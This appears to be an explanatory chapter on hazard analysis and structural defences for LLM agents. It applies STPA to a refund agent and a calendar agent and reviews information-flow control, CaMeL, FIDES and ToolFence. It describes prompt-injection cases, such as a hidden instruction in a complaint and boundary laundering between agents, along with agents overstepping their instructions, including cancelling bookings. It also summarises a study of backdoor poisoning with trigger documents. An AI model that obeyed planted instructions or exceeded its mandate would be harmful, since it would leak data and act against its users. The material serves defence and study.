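The kettle shop's data flow diagram shows how text and money move from one part to the next. It has no obvious place for the employee who is supposed to notice that refunds are going wrong, or for how that employee would find out. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts with a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. Engineers use it mainly in safety-critical fields such as aviation, and researchers have recently tried it on systems built around language models.

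### Accidents without a broken part

Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that older hazard analyses look for components that fail, and so overlook accidents in which no component fails. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs signalled touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, so the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Schneider makes a similar complaint about reviewing AI systems one component at a time, though he has attackers in mind.

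STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller is anything that makes decisions to steer something else, whether it is a program, a person or a department. It sends commands, called control actions, and receives feedback about their effects. It also has a process model, the handbook's term for its beliefs about what it controls. Such a belief might be a pilot's mental picture or a stored value in an aircraft's brake computer meaning "the plane has landed". A controller with wrong beliefs can follow its rules perfectly and still give a dangerous command.

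Missing feedback can look like human error. At the University of Graz, brake pedals kept breaking in a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. The simulator left out the small downward pitch that pilots feel as a plane comes to a stop, so they braked harder and longer than necessary. The best remedy was to give the pilots the missing feedback, rather than retrain them or buy stronger pedals.

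### The four steps at the kettle shop

The analyst first lists losses, which are things a stakeholder would find unacceptable to lose, such as money or private information. The analyst then derives hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions and that the designers have some power to prevent. "The shop has refunded more than the customer paid" is a hazard because the shop can prevent it, but "a customer lies" is not, because the shop can't. The analyst then restates each hazard as a constraint, such as "refunds for an order must never exceed its price". Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, none of which names a component. "The evaluator fails" names a component, so it is a possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who starts with causes may never look for the others.

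The second step is to draw the control structure, with the most authority at the top. At the shop, the staff who write the refund policy and choose the adapters are above the model, the model is above the payment connector, and the customer's payment account is at the bottom. Commands go down and feedback comes up. An arrow shows that a controller can send a command, without assuming that the receiver will obey. This suits language models because a model may not follow its system prompt. The drawing alone can reveal a flaw. If staff can also issue refunds by hand, the same account has two controllers, and somebody should check whether each can see what the other has done.

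In the third step, the analyst looks for contexts in which each control action would be unsafe. The handbook lists four ways this can happen and describes the list as provably complete. Here they are for two of the shop's control actions.

| How the action can be unsafe | The model's refund command | The staff's use of a new refund adapter |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | The kettle arrived cracked, but no refund goes out | Staff keep an old adapter that misapplies the current policy |
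| The controller gives it when it does harm | The order has already had a refund | The new adapter approves refunds that the policy forbids |
| The timing or order is wrong | The refund goes out before the order lookup returns | The adapter goes live before the policy it was trained for |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Doesn't apply, because a refund has no duration | The adapter stays in service after complaints begin |

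A wrong amount, such as £450 for a £45 kettle, belongs in the second row. The analyst lists an unsafe action even when a safeguard exists, because in the worst case the safeguard fails.

In the last step, the reviewer asks why each unsafe action might happen and how a correct command might not be carried out properly. A controller might have a bad rule or act on an unsafe command from another controller. It might also have wrong beliefs because feedback was false, late, misread or never part of the design.

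Suppose the payment company refunds £45 but its confirmation gets lost. Without it, the model treats the refund as failed and sends the request again, so the customer receives £90. Each request has the right account number, is below the £50 limit, and is no larger than the price of the order, so the enforced controls described earlier let both through. The connector needs another control that adds up all refunds for an order and rejects any that would take the total above the price.

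To cover security, the handbook adds the question of whether an adversary could cause the same flaw at this step, for instance by forging or blocking the feedback. An attacker who blocked confirmations could collect refunds repeatedly.

### A calendar agent with no attacker

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves calendar clashes using three tools, which list events, update an event and send an email. In the paper's example, the user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at noon the next day, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then notifies the user's colleagues in an email that reveals the medical appointment.

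The analysis starts with the people affected. The user is a direct stakeholder and values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at the meeting are indirect stakeholders who value timely notice, so another loss is a delay in hearing about the change. Working back from these losses to the behaviour that could cause them gives two requirements:

- An email about an event contains only its essential details (time, location, title and description) and leaves out private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user authorises it.
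- Whenever the agent changes an event, it promptly tells everyone else attending.

Code can't enforce these requirements yet, because somebody still has to judge what counts as private or prompt. Doshi and colleagues therefore turn them into stricter specifications. An event's details must be kept private from anyone who isn't attending, and information derived from private information is at least as private. No email may contain information that must be kept from its recipient. After each update, the agent's next step must be to send one email to every attendee. Bob isn't attending the medical appointment, so emails to him can't include its title, and no model has to infer from the title that the appointment is sensitive.

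The specifications lead to rules of four kinds:

| Kind of rule | In the calendar agent |
|---|---|
| Block | Private data may not go into an email |
| Require | Every update must be followed by one email to each attendee |
| Allow without asking | The first email to each attendee after an update |
| Ask the user to confirm | Whether to include private information in an email |

These rules can conflict. One cautious policy in the paper blocks all emails once the agent has listed the user's events. That would prevent the leak, but an agent that has to list events to find a clash could then never send the notice needed to meet the second requirement. A reviewer looking only for leaks might approve the policy. A reviewer using STPA would reject it, because STPA's list of unsafe control actions includes failing to give one, and without the notice Bob would be left waiting alone at noon. The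 paper also suggests hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, which would satisfy both requirements.

A program outside the agent would have to intercept each tool call and apply the rules. Doshi and colleagues checked a formal model of the rules but had not yet built that program. The program would also need reliable labels for each tool. MCP has only optional hints about what a tool does, so the researchers propose requiring every tool to declare its capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and whether its output is trustworthy. A company can probably rely on such labels for its own tools, but someone would first have to verify the labels on tools from an open market.

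### A team that changes the model

The calendar example focuses on the agent and its tools. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, add the people who run a system to the drawing. They analysed an assistant that recommends hiking trails, based on one available inside ChatGPT. It consists of little more than a system prompt and a connection to a trail database.

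With GPT-4o suggesting entries, they listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. They then merged the hazards into 50, still five times the handbook's upper guideline. Some of the 50 aren't hazards as the handbook defines them. For example, "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing control. But they also found hazards they say they would not have anticipated otherwise, such as recommending a trail during hazardous conditions.

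Their treatment of model changes is the part most relevant to AI systems in general. Their drawing shows data scientists switching model versions or rewriting prompts as a control action, so the analysis covers these changes like any other control action. The data scientists might upgrade too early because they trust the new version's improvements and don't check how it works with the trail database. They might also act too late because they have too much data and poor tools for making sense of it. A data flow diagram may well show a new model reaching the live service, but it doesn't prompt the reviewer to ask what the people who approved the model knew at the time.

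The researchers used the same analysis to find a weakness in their own first design. They had added a dashboard for monitoring the assistant, but nothing ensured that an operator would look at it regularly or keep paying attention after many false alarms. They concluded that the team needed automatic alerts, a process for getting rid of false ones, and a named person to check in with the operator each month.

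This is a position paper with one worked example, and nobody tested whether the added controls reduced harm. The researchers designed controls for only three of the 50 hazards: weak personalisation, the lack of monitoring, and the lack of a way to withdraw consent. They designed none for trails in hazardous conditions. STPA can bring a serious hazard to a team's attention, but the team still has to choose to work on it.

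### The person who approves

Designers often require a person to approve risky actions. In STPA, that person is another controller and can fail in the same ways as the others. An employee who approves refunds at the shop may approve a bad refund, refuse a good one, or answer too late. To decide well, they must see what the command will do, including the amount, the account and any earlier refunds for the order. They must also know the policy well enough to judge the case and have time to think before the next request arrives. A "don't ask again" button adds another problem, because it turns one approval into a standing permission that can outlast the situation in which the person gave it.

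The calendar user approved the new meeting time but not the wording of the email. Treating that approval as covering the wording too would mean assuming that the user knew what the email would say.

The best recent data on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its default settings required approval for every file write and shell command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and a later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless. The later post also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. People may read a plan more carefully than a single command, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

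An experiment in the same post gives more direct evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people get used to clicking "approve".

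These figures probably don't carry over exactly to ordinary work. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, and Anthropic published the results in support of a product that replaces the prompts. But its usage data show a similar pattern: 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites another Anthropic study, which found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience.

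Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* concludes from the 93% figure that human approval isn't working as designed. I think the evidence supports this for frequent prompts about single commands.

 It doesn't settle how well people handle a rare request about something that matters, which none of these studies measured.

Anthropic responded by letting a classifier make most of the decisions, which has been the default for new sessions on several plans since August 2026. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands used in the experiment, but in STPA's terms it is one more controller with gaps in its feedback. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not tool results or the agent's explanations, so that planted text and persuasive excuses can't influence its decisions. As a result, when an agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine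 whether the agent looked up the job number or invented it. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

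Doshi and colleagues would ask the user only when a decision could lead to an actual loss. At the shop, code would then handle ordinary refunds within fixed limits, and only the exceptions would go to an employee, who would see the order's refund history on the same screen.

### What each drawing makes easy to find

Tracing data flows leads a reviewer to attackers more directly than tracing control does. On the shop's data flow diagram, the courier's delivery note crosses a trust boundary, so the reviewer checks it. In the control structure, the courier controls nothing, and the note is a small part of the feedback from an order lookup. An analyst would reach the note only in the fourth step, when asking how an adversary could tamper with that feedback.

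The control structure also deliberately leaves out technical detail. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to label what a command does and to ignore, at first, the medium that carries it. In the OpenClaw case, customer records could leak through an image address that the Telegram app fetched automatically. Nobody designed that fetch as a command, so a diagram of the intended commands could easily omit it.

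STPA is better at finding things that should exist but don't. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists missing requirements, flawed assumptions and human confusion among the causes STPA can uncover. The analyst starts with a responsibility, works out what the controller must know to fulfil it, and then looks for the feedback that would supply this knowledge. The shop's staff are responsible for withdrawing a bad refund adapter, so they need to know how many refunds were wrong. But the evaluator scores only the drafted replies, so no feedback about wrong refunds reaches the staff. A reviewer who checks the existing arrows one by one would miss this gap, because the missing feedback has no arrow.

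The two methods overlap. Van hamme and colleagues also worked backwards from harm, and their attack trees included an honest mistake in a database command. A team with time for only one method could start with flow tracing if strangers can write text that the model reads, or with STPA if the main worry is a trusted system doing the wrong thing, though the kettle shop has both problems.

### How quickly the analysis grows

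Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, estimate the work for a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions. Each action can be unsafe in four ways, and each unsafe action can have four types of loss scenario:

20 × 4 = 80 unsafe control actions

80 × 4 = 320 loss scenarios

This is a potential total, not a count from a real project, and some combinations won't apply, such as the duration of a refund. By this arithmetic, each control action adds at most 16 scenarios, which is slower than the exponential growth the paper warns of. The total can still rise quickly because new components bring new commands. If every component could give every other component one command, 5 components would have 20 control actions and 10 would have 90, which makes up to 1,440 scenarios.

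Leveson and Thomas say that STPA takes much less time and money than traditional hazard analyses. But they are promoting their own method, and even if they are right, the comparison means little to a software team that does no hazard analysis. Hong and colleagues found that their analysis of a simple trail assistant quickly became unmanageable, and that without technical support it could feel like paperwork for its own sake.

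Language models can write the lists quickly and cheaply. GPT-4o went through all 145 losses for the trail assistant in a few minutes for less than two dollars. Checking the results is harder. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which at most about half of the generated entries were correct, and they have an engineer review every suggestion. But an engineer who has to accept or reject 320 suggestions in a row may stop reading them carefully, like a developer clicking through permission prompts.

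The handbook limits the work by starting with a coarse drawing and adding detail where it matters. Since every entry traces back to a loss, a team can begin with the worst losses. The kettle shop could start with the refund, the email, the memory write and the release of a new adapter. Those four control actions give at most 64 scenarios.

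## What can be proved about a boundary

STPA gives the kettle shop a list of unsafe commands, and an attack tree gives it a list of paths to harm. A designer can prove that some of these can't happen. A structural guarantee is a property that holds whatever the model outputs, as long as the stated assumptions are true. "No refund exceeds the price of its order" can be a structural guarantee. An engineer can prove it without predicting the model's output, by examining the payment connector's code and confirming that every refund goes through the connector, as with Anderson's reference monitor. "The model never misreads a complaint" can't be a structural guarantee, because it is a claim about the model's output.

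The refund limit is easy to enforce because the connector can read the amount. A rule about where text came from is harder to enforce, because an email doesn't show whether its contents are private or whether a stranger prompted the model to send it. Information-flow control tracks this by labelling data by secrecy and trustworthiness, and it blocks flows that break a rule about the labels.

### Labels that only get stricter

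Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply the standard mathematics to agents. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which is the set of people who may read it. The symbol ⊑ means "is no stricter than":

T ⊑ U

{Ana, Priya, Tom} ⊑ {Ana, Priya}

Untrusted data counts as stricter because the system may do less with it. A smaller set of readers is stricter for the same reason.

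Data derived from several sources takes the mildest label that is at least as strict as all of theirs. This label is called the join, written ⊔:

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y), if z derives from x and y

So T ⊔ U = U, and one untrusted source makes the result untrusted. For sets of readers, the join is the intersection. If Ana, Priya and Tom may read one document and Ana, Priya and Lee may read another, only Ana and Priya may read a summary of both. A model's output takes the join of the labels on everything in its context, since nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced it.

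A policy sets the strictest label allowed for the decision to call a tool and for each of the call's arguments. Code outside the model lets the call through only if

label(decision) ⊑ limit(decision), and label(argument) ⊑ limit(argument) for every argument

Suppose Ana, who works at the kettle shop, asks an assistant to summarise this week's complaints and email the summary to Priya, the product manager. Customers wrote the complaints, so they are untrusted. Only Ana and Priya may read them. One complaint contains a hidden instruction to send the whole file to an outside address. The shop's policy for email requires a trusted decision, a trusted recipient address, and a recipient who is allowed to read the body, but the body may be untrusted.

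| | Send the summary to Priya | Send the file to the outside address |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the decision | Ana's request (T) | A context containing the complaints (U) |
| Source of the address | Ana's request (T) | A complaint (U) |
| May the recipient read the body? | Yes | No |
| Result | Permitted | Blocked |

The second email fails all three tests, and failing any one would block it. The code doesn't have to detect that the hidden instruction is an attack.

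The first email passes only if the decision to send it depended on Ana's request alone. An ordinary agent reads the complaints to summarise them, which makes its whole context untrusted. The email to Priya then fails too, because the code can't determine whether Ana or a complaint prompted it. Costa and colleagues measured this effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. Adding label checks to an ordinary agent running GPT-4o reduced the share of tasks it completed from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20% in Slack.

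### Planning without reading

Two systems from 2025 reduce this loss by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans. Both build on Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern, in which a privileged model chooses actions and a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text.

Debenedetti and colleagues designed one of them, CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it handles a request:

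1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program that does the whole task.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the result of each tool call in a variable, which the privileged model never sees.
3. Where the task requires understanding some text, the program passes the variable to the quarantined model and stores the answer in another variable.
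4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks the policy before each tool call.

For Ana's request, the program would fetch the complaints, have the quarantined model summarise them, and email the summary to Priya. The hidden instruction could spoil the summary, but it couldn't cause a second email because the program has no line that sends one. This property is called control-flow integrity. The agent can take only the actions in a plan fixed by trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a branch.

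The other system is Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built to plan one step at a time:

1. After each tool call, FIDES compares the labels on the result with the label on the planner's context. It hides any stricter field in a variable and shows the planner the rest.
2. The planner can pass a hidden variable to another tool or have the quarantined model process it. It can also open the variable, but the context then takes on the stricter label.
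3. Before each tool call, a policy engine applies the label condition.

Planning in steps helps when the next action depends on what the data contains. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to look through three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The planner asks the quarantined model for only a yes or no and reads the answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. The yes or no is still untrusted data, but a policy can make an exception for it because a single bit is too small to contain an instruction. A malicious email could still put a bogus meeting in the calendar.

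### What the protection costs

The table shows the results for FIDES and an ordinary agent, both using GPT-4o. The first four columns give the percentage of tasks completed without attacks. The last column gives the number of successful attacks in a separate test, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
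|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES without checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

Hiding the text without the checks stopped most attacks but not all, because the planner could still open a variable and follow the instructions in it. The checks provide the guarantee, and hiding the text makes them practical.

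The paper mainly compares the two agents with checks, and FIDES completes about 8 percentage points more tasks on average. But a team deciding whether to add any protection would compare the first row with the last. Averaged equally over the four settings, completion falls from 84% to 50%. Many of the lost banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points.

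Figures for CaMeL are harder to compare because Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a 67% completion rate on AgentDojo but no matching figure for an unprotected agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared newer models with and without CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, where a lead agent delegates professional tasks to four specialised agents. Giving every agent CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These tests enforced control-flow integrity but no rules about who may read what, and such rules would probably have lowered completion further.

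Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object that such comparisons make the unprotected agent look better than it is, because in practice an agent without guarantees asks a person to approve each consequential action. They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that an agent finished without needing any approval. With o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24.3% of the tasks this way, the ordinary agent with labels 35.5%, and FIDES 50.1%. Their successor to FIDES, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. Prudentia shows the planner the labels and policies so that the planner can look for a plan that complies.

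Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of untrusted data. Vouching for an email that lists ten tasks takes one decision instead of ten, but the system will then also trust any instruction hidden in the email. Labels greatly reduce how often the system relies on a person's decision, but they don't make that decision more reliable. The evaluation assumes that people would stop any malicious call referred to them, but most testers in Anthropic's permission experiment approved the dangerous command.

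How much usefulness a defence loses also depends on the tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen et al., 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. It adds 60 tasks that all require this, for example because a checkout page asks the shopper to log in first. CaMeL and other defences that rely on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness on these tasks. The comparison used GPT-4o, and a newer planner could write more branches in advance, but not for steps it had no way to foresee.

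Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are a demanding case because almost anything might appear on it. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write out fallbacks for whatever it might meet. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan never ran. The design kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports higher completion with isolation, by 8.6 points for a small model and 2.5 for a larger one. However, only the protected agents had GPT-5 as their planner, so these gains don't show how much isolation itself reduces performance.

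### Two safe agents can make an unsafe system

A guarantee for one agent may not hold after a handover to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. A user asked the lead agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The lead agent got the records from a database agent, had its quarantined model summarise them, and wrote to a notification agent asking it to send the summary to Julie.

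The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The instruction didn't reach the database agent's planner or the lead agent's planner, so both agents followed their plans correctly. But the lead agent included the summary, with the instruction in it, in its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated that message as its user's request and passed it to its own planner, which added the email to its plan. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because the text loses its untrusted label when one agent passes it to another.

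They also proved that the problem extends beyond one design. In any such hierarchy with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will break control-flow integrity for the whole system if an agent can put a tool's result into a request to another agent.

Multi-CaMeL, the proposed remedy, splits each message between agents in two. One part holds instructions, and the interpreter rejects it if it depends on the output of any tool. The other holds data, which keeps its labels and stays hidden from the receiving planner. In tests with 949 attacks on each of five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the extra protection lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

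GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, so the benchmark can't show that protection helps that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity, because the attacks were fixed in advance and adaptive attackers in large trials have broken every frontier model tested. A reviewer can look for laundering on the data flow diagram by checking whether each arrow between agents carries the labels.

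### Checking the calendar agent's rules

Designers can also have a program search for a way around their rules. Doshi and colleagues did this for the calendar agent using Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. They described the tools, the messages and the labels, and defined a leak as private data reaching a tool that isn't authorised to receive it. Alloy's analyser then tried every possible sequence of events up to a fixed size.

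Without the rules, the analysis quickly found a sequence that put private data in an outgoing email. With the rules, it found no such sequence, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the attendees. The second check mattered because a rule that blocked everything would also have prevented every leak.

The check is bounded, meaning the analyser considers only a limited number of steps and objects. With a limit of ten steps, it would miss a leak that takes eleven, and with a limit of three attendees, it would miss a mistake that appears only with a fourth. Alloy users accept this because, in their experience, most design errors show up in small examples, but this has not been proved. A proof by induction has no such limit, because it shows that the system starts in a safe state and that no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one.

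The analysis also assumed the labels were correct, and the program that would enforce the rules did not yet exist. The result is still good evidence that the rules are consistent and do what their authors intended.

### Something safe to fall back on

Blocking an action makes a system safe only if it is safe not to act. Aircraft engineers can't assume this, because a plane can't stop in mid-air. They use runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted checker supervises a complicated controller. The best-known version is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify normally runs the system. A simpler one performs less well, but engineers can prove that it keeps the system safe. A monitor hands control to the simple controller when the complex one is about to put the system in a dangerous state.

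The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The rule is then:

allow the complex controller's next action only if every state it could lead to is in R; otherwise switch

If the system starts in R, it stays there whatever the complex controller does, even if that controller is a language model. The argument assumes that the monitor reads the system's state correctly and switches in time. It also assumes that R isn't empty, since without a safe fallback the monitor has nothing to switch to.

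For refunds, the kettle shop's fallback is to queue the request for an employee, which works well because a late refund does little harm. A fallback for the calendar agent is harder to find, because once the agent has moved the meeting, blocking its email leaves Bob waiting alone at noon. Code could instead send a fixed message containing only the new time, without involving the model. The monitor would have to confirm that this message can be sent before it allows the agent to move the meeting.

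*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes six responses for cases where a plain yes or no is not enough: pause, refer the action to a person, reduce the agent's permissions, change the action's arguments, defer it, or undo it. An action goes ahead only if every layer of enforcement confirms it. Blocking unconfirmed actions works well for a refund, but stopping halfway through a change to several linked records can leave them inconsistent.

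### Enforced or model-based controls

The case for enforced controls is that a guarantee also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. Kolluri and colleagues left model-based defences out of their comparison on the grounds that they offer no guarantee.

The strongest objection is that labels record where text came from, not what it means. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to log in to a website. The site emails a one-time code with instructions to enter it on a confirmation page. The agent has to follow these instructions to log in, even though they come from an outside party. A label can't distinguish them from an attacker's instructions, but a model often can.

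Enforcement also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues inferred who may read an email from its sender and recipients, but acknowledge that people may have shared it more widely. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. If it marks too few, the guarantee won't cover attacks through the fields it missed. If it marks more to be safe, the agent will complete fewer tasks than the published figures suggest.

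Model-based controls can also interfere with legitimate tasks. A filter tested in *AutoDojo* (2026) stopped every fixed attack but cut ordinary task completion from 89.5% to 54.4%, and attackers who adapted to it still got through. On the tasks that Li, Wen and colleagues wrote, some filters misclassified so many helpful instructions as attacks that the agents completed almost none of them.

ToolFence combines the two kinds. A model that sees only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions writes a list of permissions, such as paying $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill. Code then checks every call against the list. If an attacker's message substitutes another account, the code blocks the payment because the recipient didn't come from the bill, even though the tool and the amount still match. When the agent needs a permission that isn't on the list, a separate model decides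 whether to add it. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, this cut successful attacks from 21.2% to zero and lowered task completion by only 2 points. In a smaller timing test, tasks took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence as without protection, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL.

The code enforces whatever permissions the models have granted, so an attacker who can't get past the code can still try to make a harmful step look necessary to the model that adds permissions. Zero successful attacks on one benchmark is a good result, but it isn't a guarantee like CaMeL's control-flow integrity.

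Both camps put a rule in code and differ mainly over who decides the cases the rule can't settle. Prudentia refers these to a person, while ToolFence refers them to a model. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did, which suggests that a model is the better judge of frequent, small exceptions. When an exception is rare but could do serious damage, a team would do better to keep the strict rule and accept that some legitimate tasks will fail, because a persistent attacker needs the model to be wrong only once.

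### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the paths in its model of the system. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers data that the agent passes on directly but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools. Tallam and Miller describe a program that requests a web page a secret number of times. None of the requests contains the number, but anyone with access to the server's log can learn it by counting them. Costa and colleagues rejected a stronger property that would prevent this because it would in effect ban every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything secret.

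FIDES also checks tool calls but does not check replies to the user by default. This would matter in the OpenClaw case, where customer records could leak through an image address in a reply. The FIDES design allows checks on replies, but somebody has to notice that they are needed.

Other gaps come from assumptions about who can be trusted. CaMeL and FIDES both trust the user, the planning model and the tools, so Kolluri and colleagues treat malicious tool descriptions as out of scope. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the publisher in Schneider's attack tree, who plants instructions in an MCP tool's description.

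Even a permitted flow can carry the wrong content. A complaint could include an instruction for the quarantined model to report that the kettles are safe, and Priya would receive a false summary in a correctly authorised email. Costa and colleagues didn't count attacks that change only the text as successful. The content can also be wrong without an attacker. When the OpenClaw agent left out the word "unpaid" and cancelled every old booking, it was acting on a trusted request, so a check on integrity labels would have let the command through.

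Misleading content on a screen can also steer the agent. Foerster and colleagues showed that if the plan includes a branch for closing cookie notices, an advertisement made to look like one can get the agent to click on it and open a malicious site. The agent never leaves its plan, so control-flow integrity holds. Rules about data help little because a click might close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer.

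Finally, the software may differ from the model that was proved safe. The earlier f-secure design by Wu and colleagues came with a formal model and a proof, but Costa and colleagues report that untrusted data could still indirectly influence the plans in the working version. Tallam and Miller recommend a machine-checked proof for CaMeL's interpreter, which they say rests on benchmark results so far. Tallam says the five-plane architecture's main properties rest on structural arguments rather than formal proof, and has tested the core of the policy engine but not a complete system with a live agent.

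## Experiments on data, memory and tools

Researchers have to measure how often a forum post or a tool's description will mislead the model, because nobody can prove it the way an engineer can prove what the kettle shop's payment connector will refuse. They plant such content and watch what the system does. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system did what the attacker wanted. Studies count attempts in different ways, so their rates can rarely be compared.

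### Poisoned documents in a retrieval store

An attacker poisons a retrieval store by adding a document that the system later finds and uses. An attacker could do this at the shop without breaking in, because its index adds new forum posts every night.

Models from 2026 are still vulnerable. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) tests agents through their skills, packages of instructions and files that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. Nine set-ups, with models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, each faced five cases of poisoned documents or knowledge. The attacks succeeded in two to four of the five cases in every set-up, and in 26 of 45 attempts overall. Attempts to compromise a software dependency or plugin succeeded only 4 times in 45. Five cases are too few to rank the models, and the gap between the two kinds of attack may partly reflect how well the designers wrote each case.

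A document can also carry a falsehood instead of an instruction. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues at NVIDIA and the AI security firm Lakera tested this in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) by putting false statements into text that an AI research assistant had retrieved. Wrong figures for a report on Amazon's finances got through at least once. False claims about medicine never fully succeeded in 105 runs. The assistant was working from 43 medical papers, which may have outweighed the planted claims.

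The shop's best control here is to limit who can write to the data store. Staff could keep the refund policy in an index that only they can edit, and code could search only that index when a request concerns a refund. Forum posts would still be available for questions about descaling a kettle. Ghosh and colleagues recommend a graded version, with trust tiers for sources and scans of retrieved text, but warn that such filters can exclude relevant documents. A staff-only index doesn't protect against an outdated policy that somebody forgot to delete, so the payment connector still needs its refund limit.

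### Why the number of poisoned documents matters

Staff can delete a poisoned document from an index, but they cannot delete it from a model that has already trained on it. Attackers use poisoned training data to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the training data to poison a model. Larger models looked safer under this assumption because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever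 the trigger appeared.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each model's clean training text. With 250 documents the backdoor worked at every size, and with 100 it didn't. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't change the result.

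For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned share was tiny:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens each = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% of the training text

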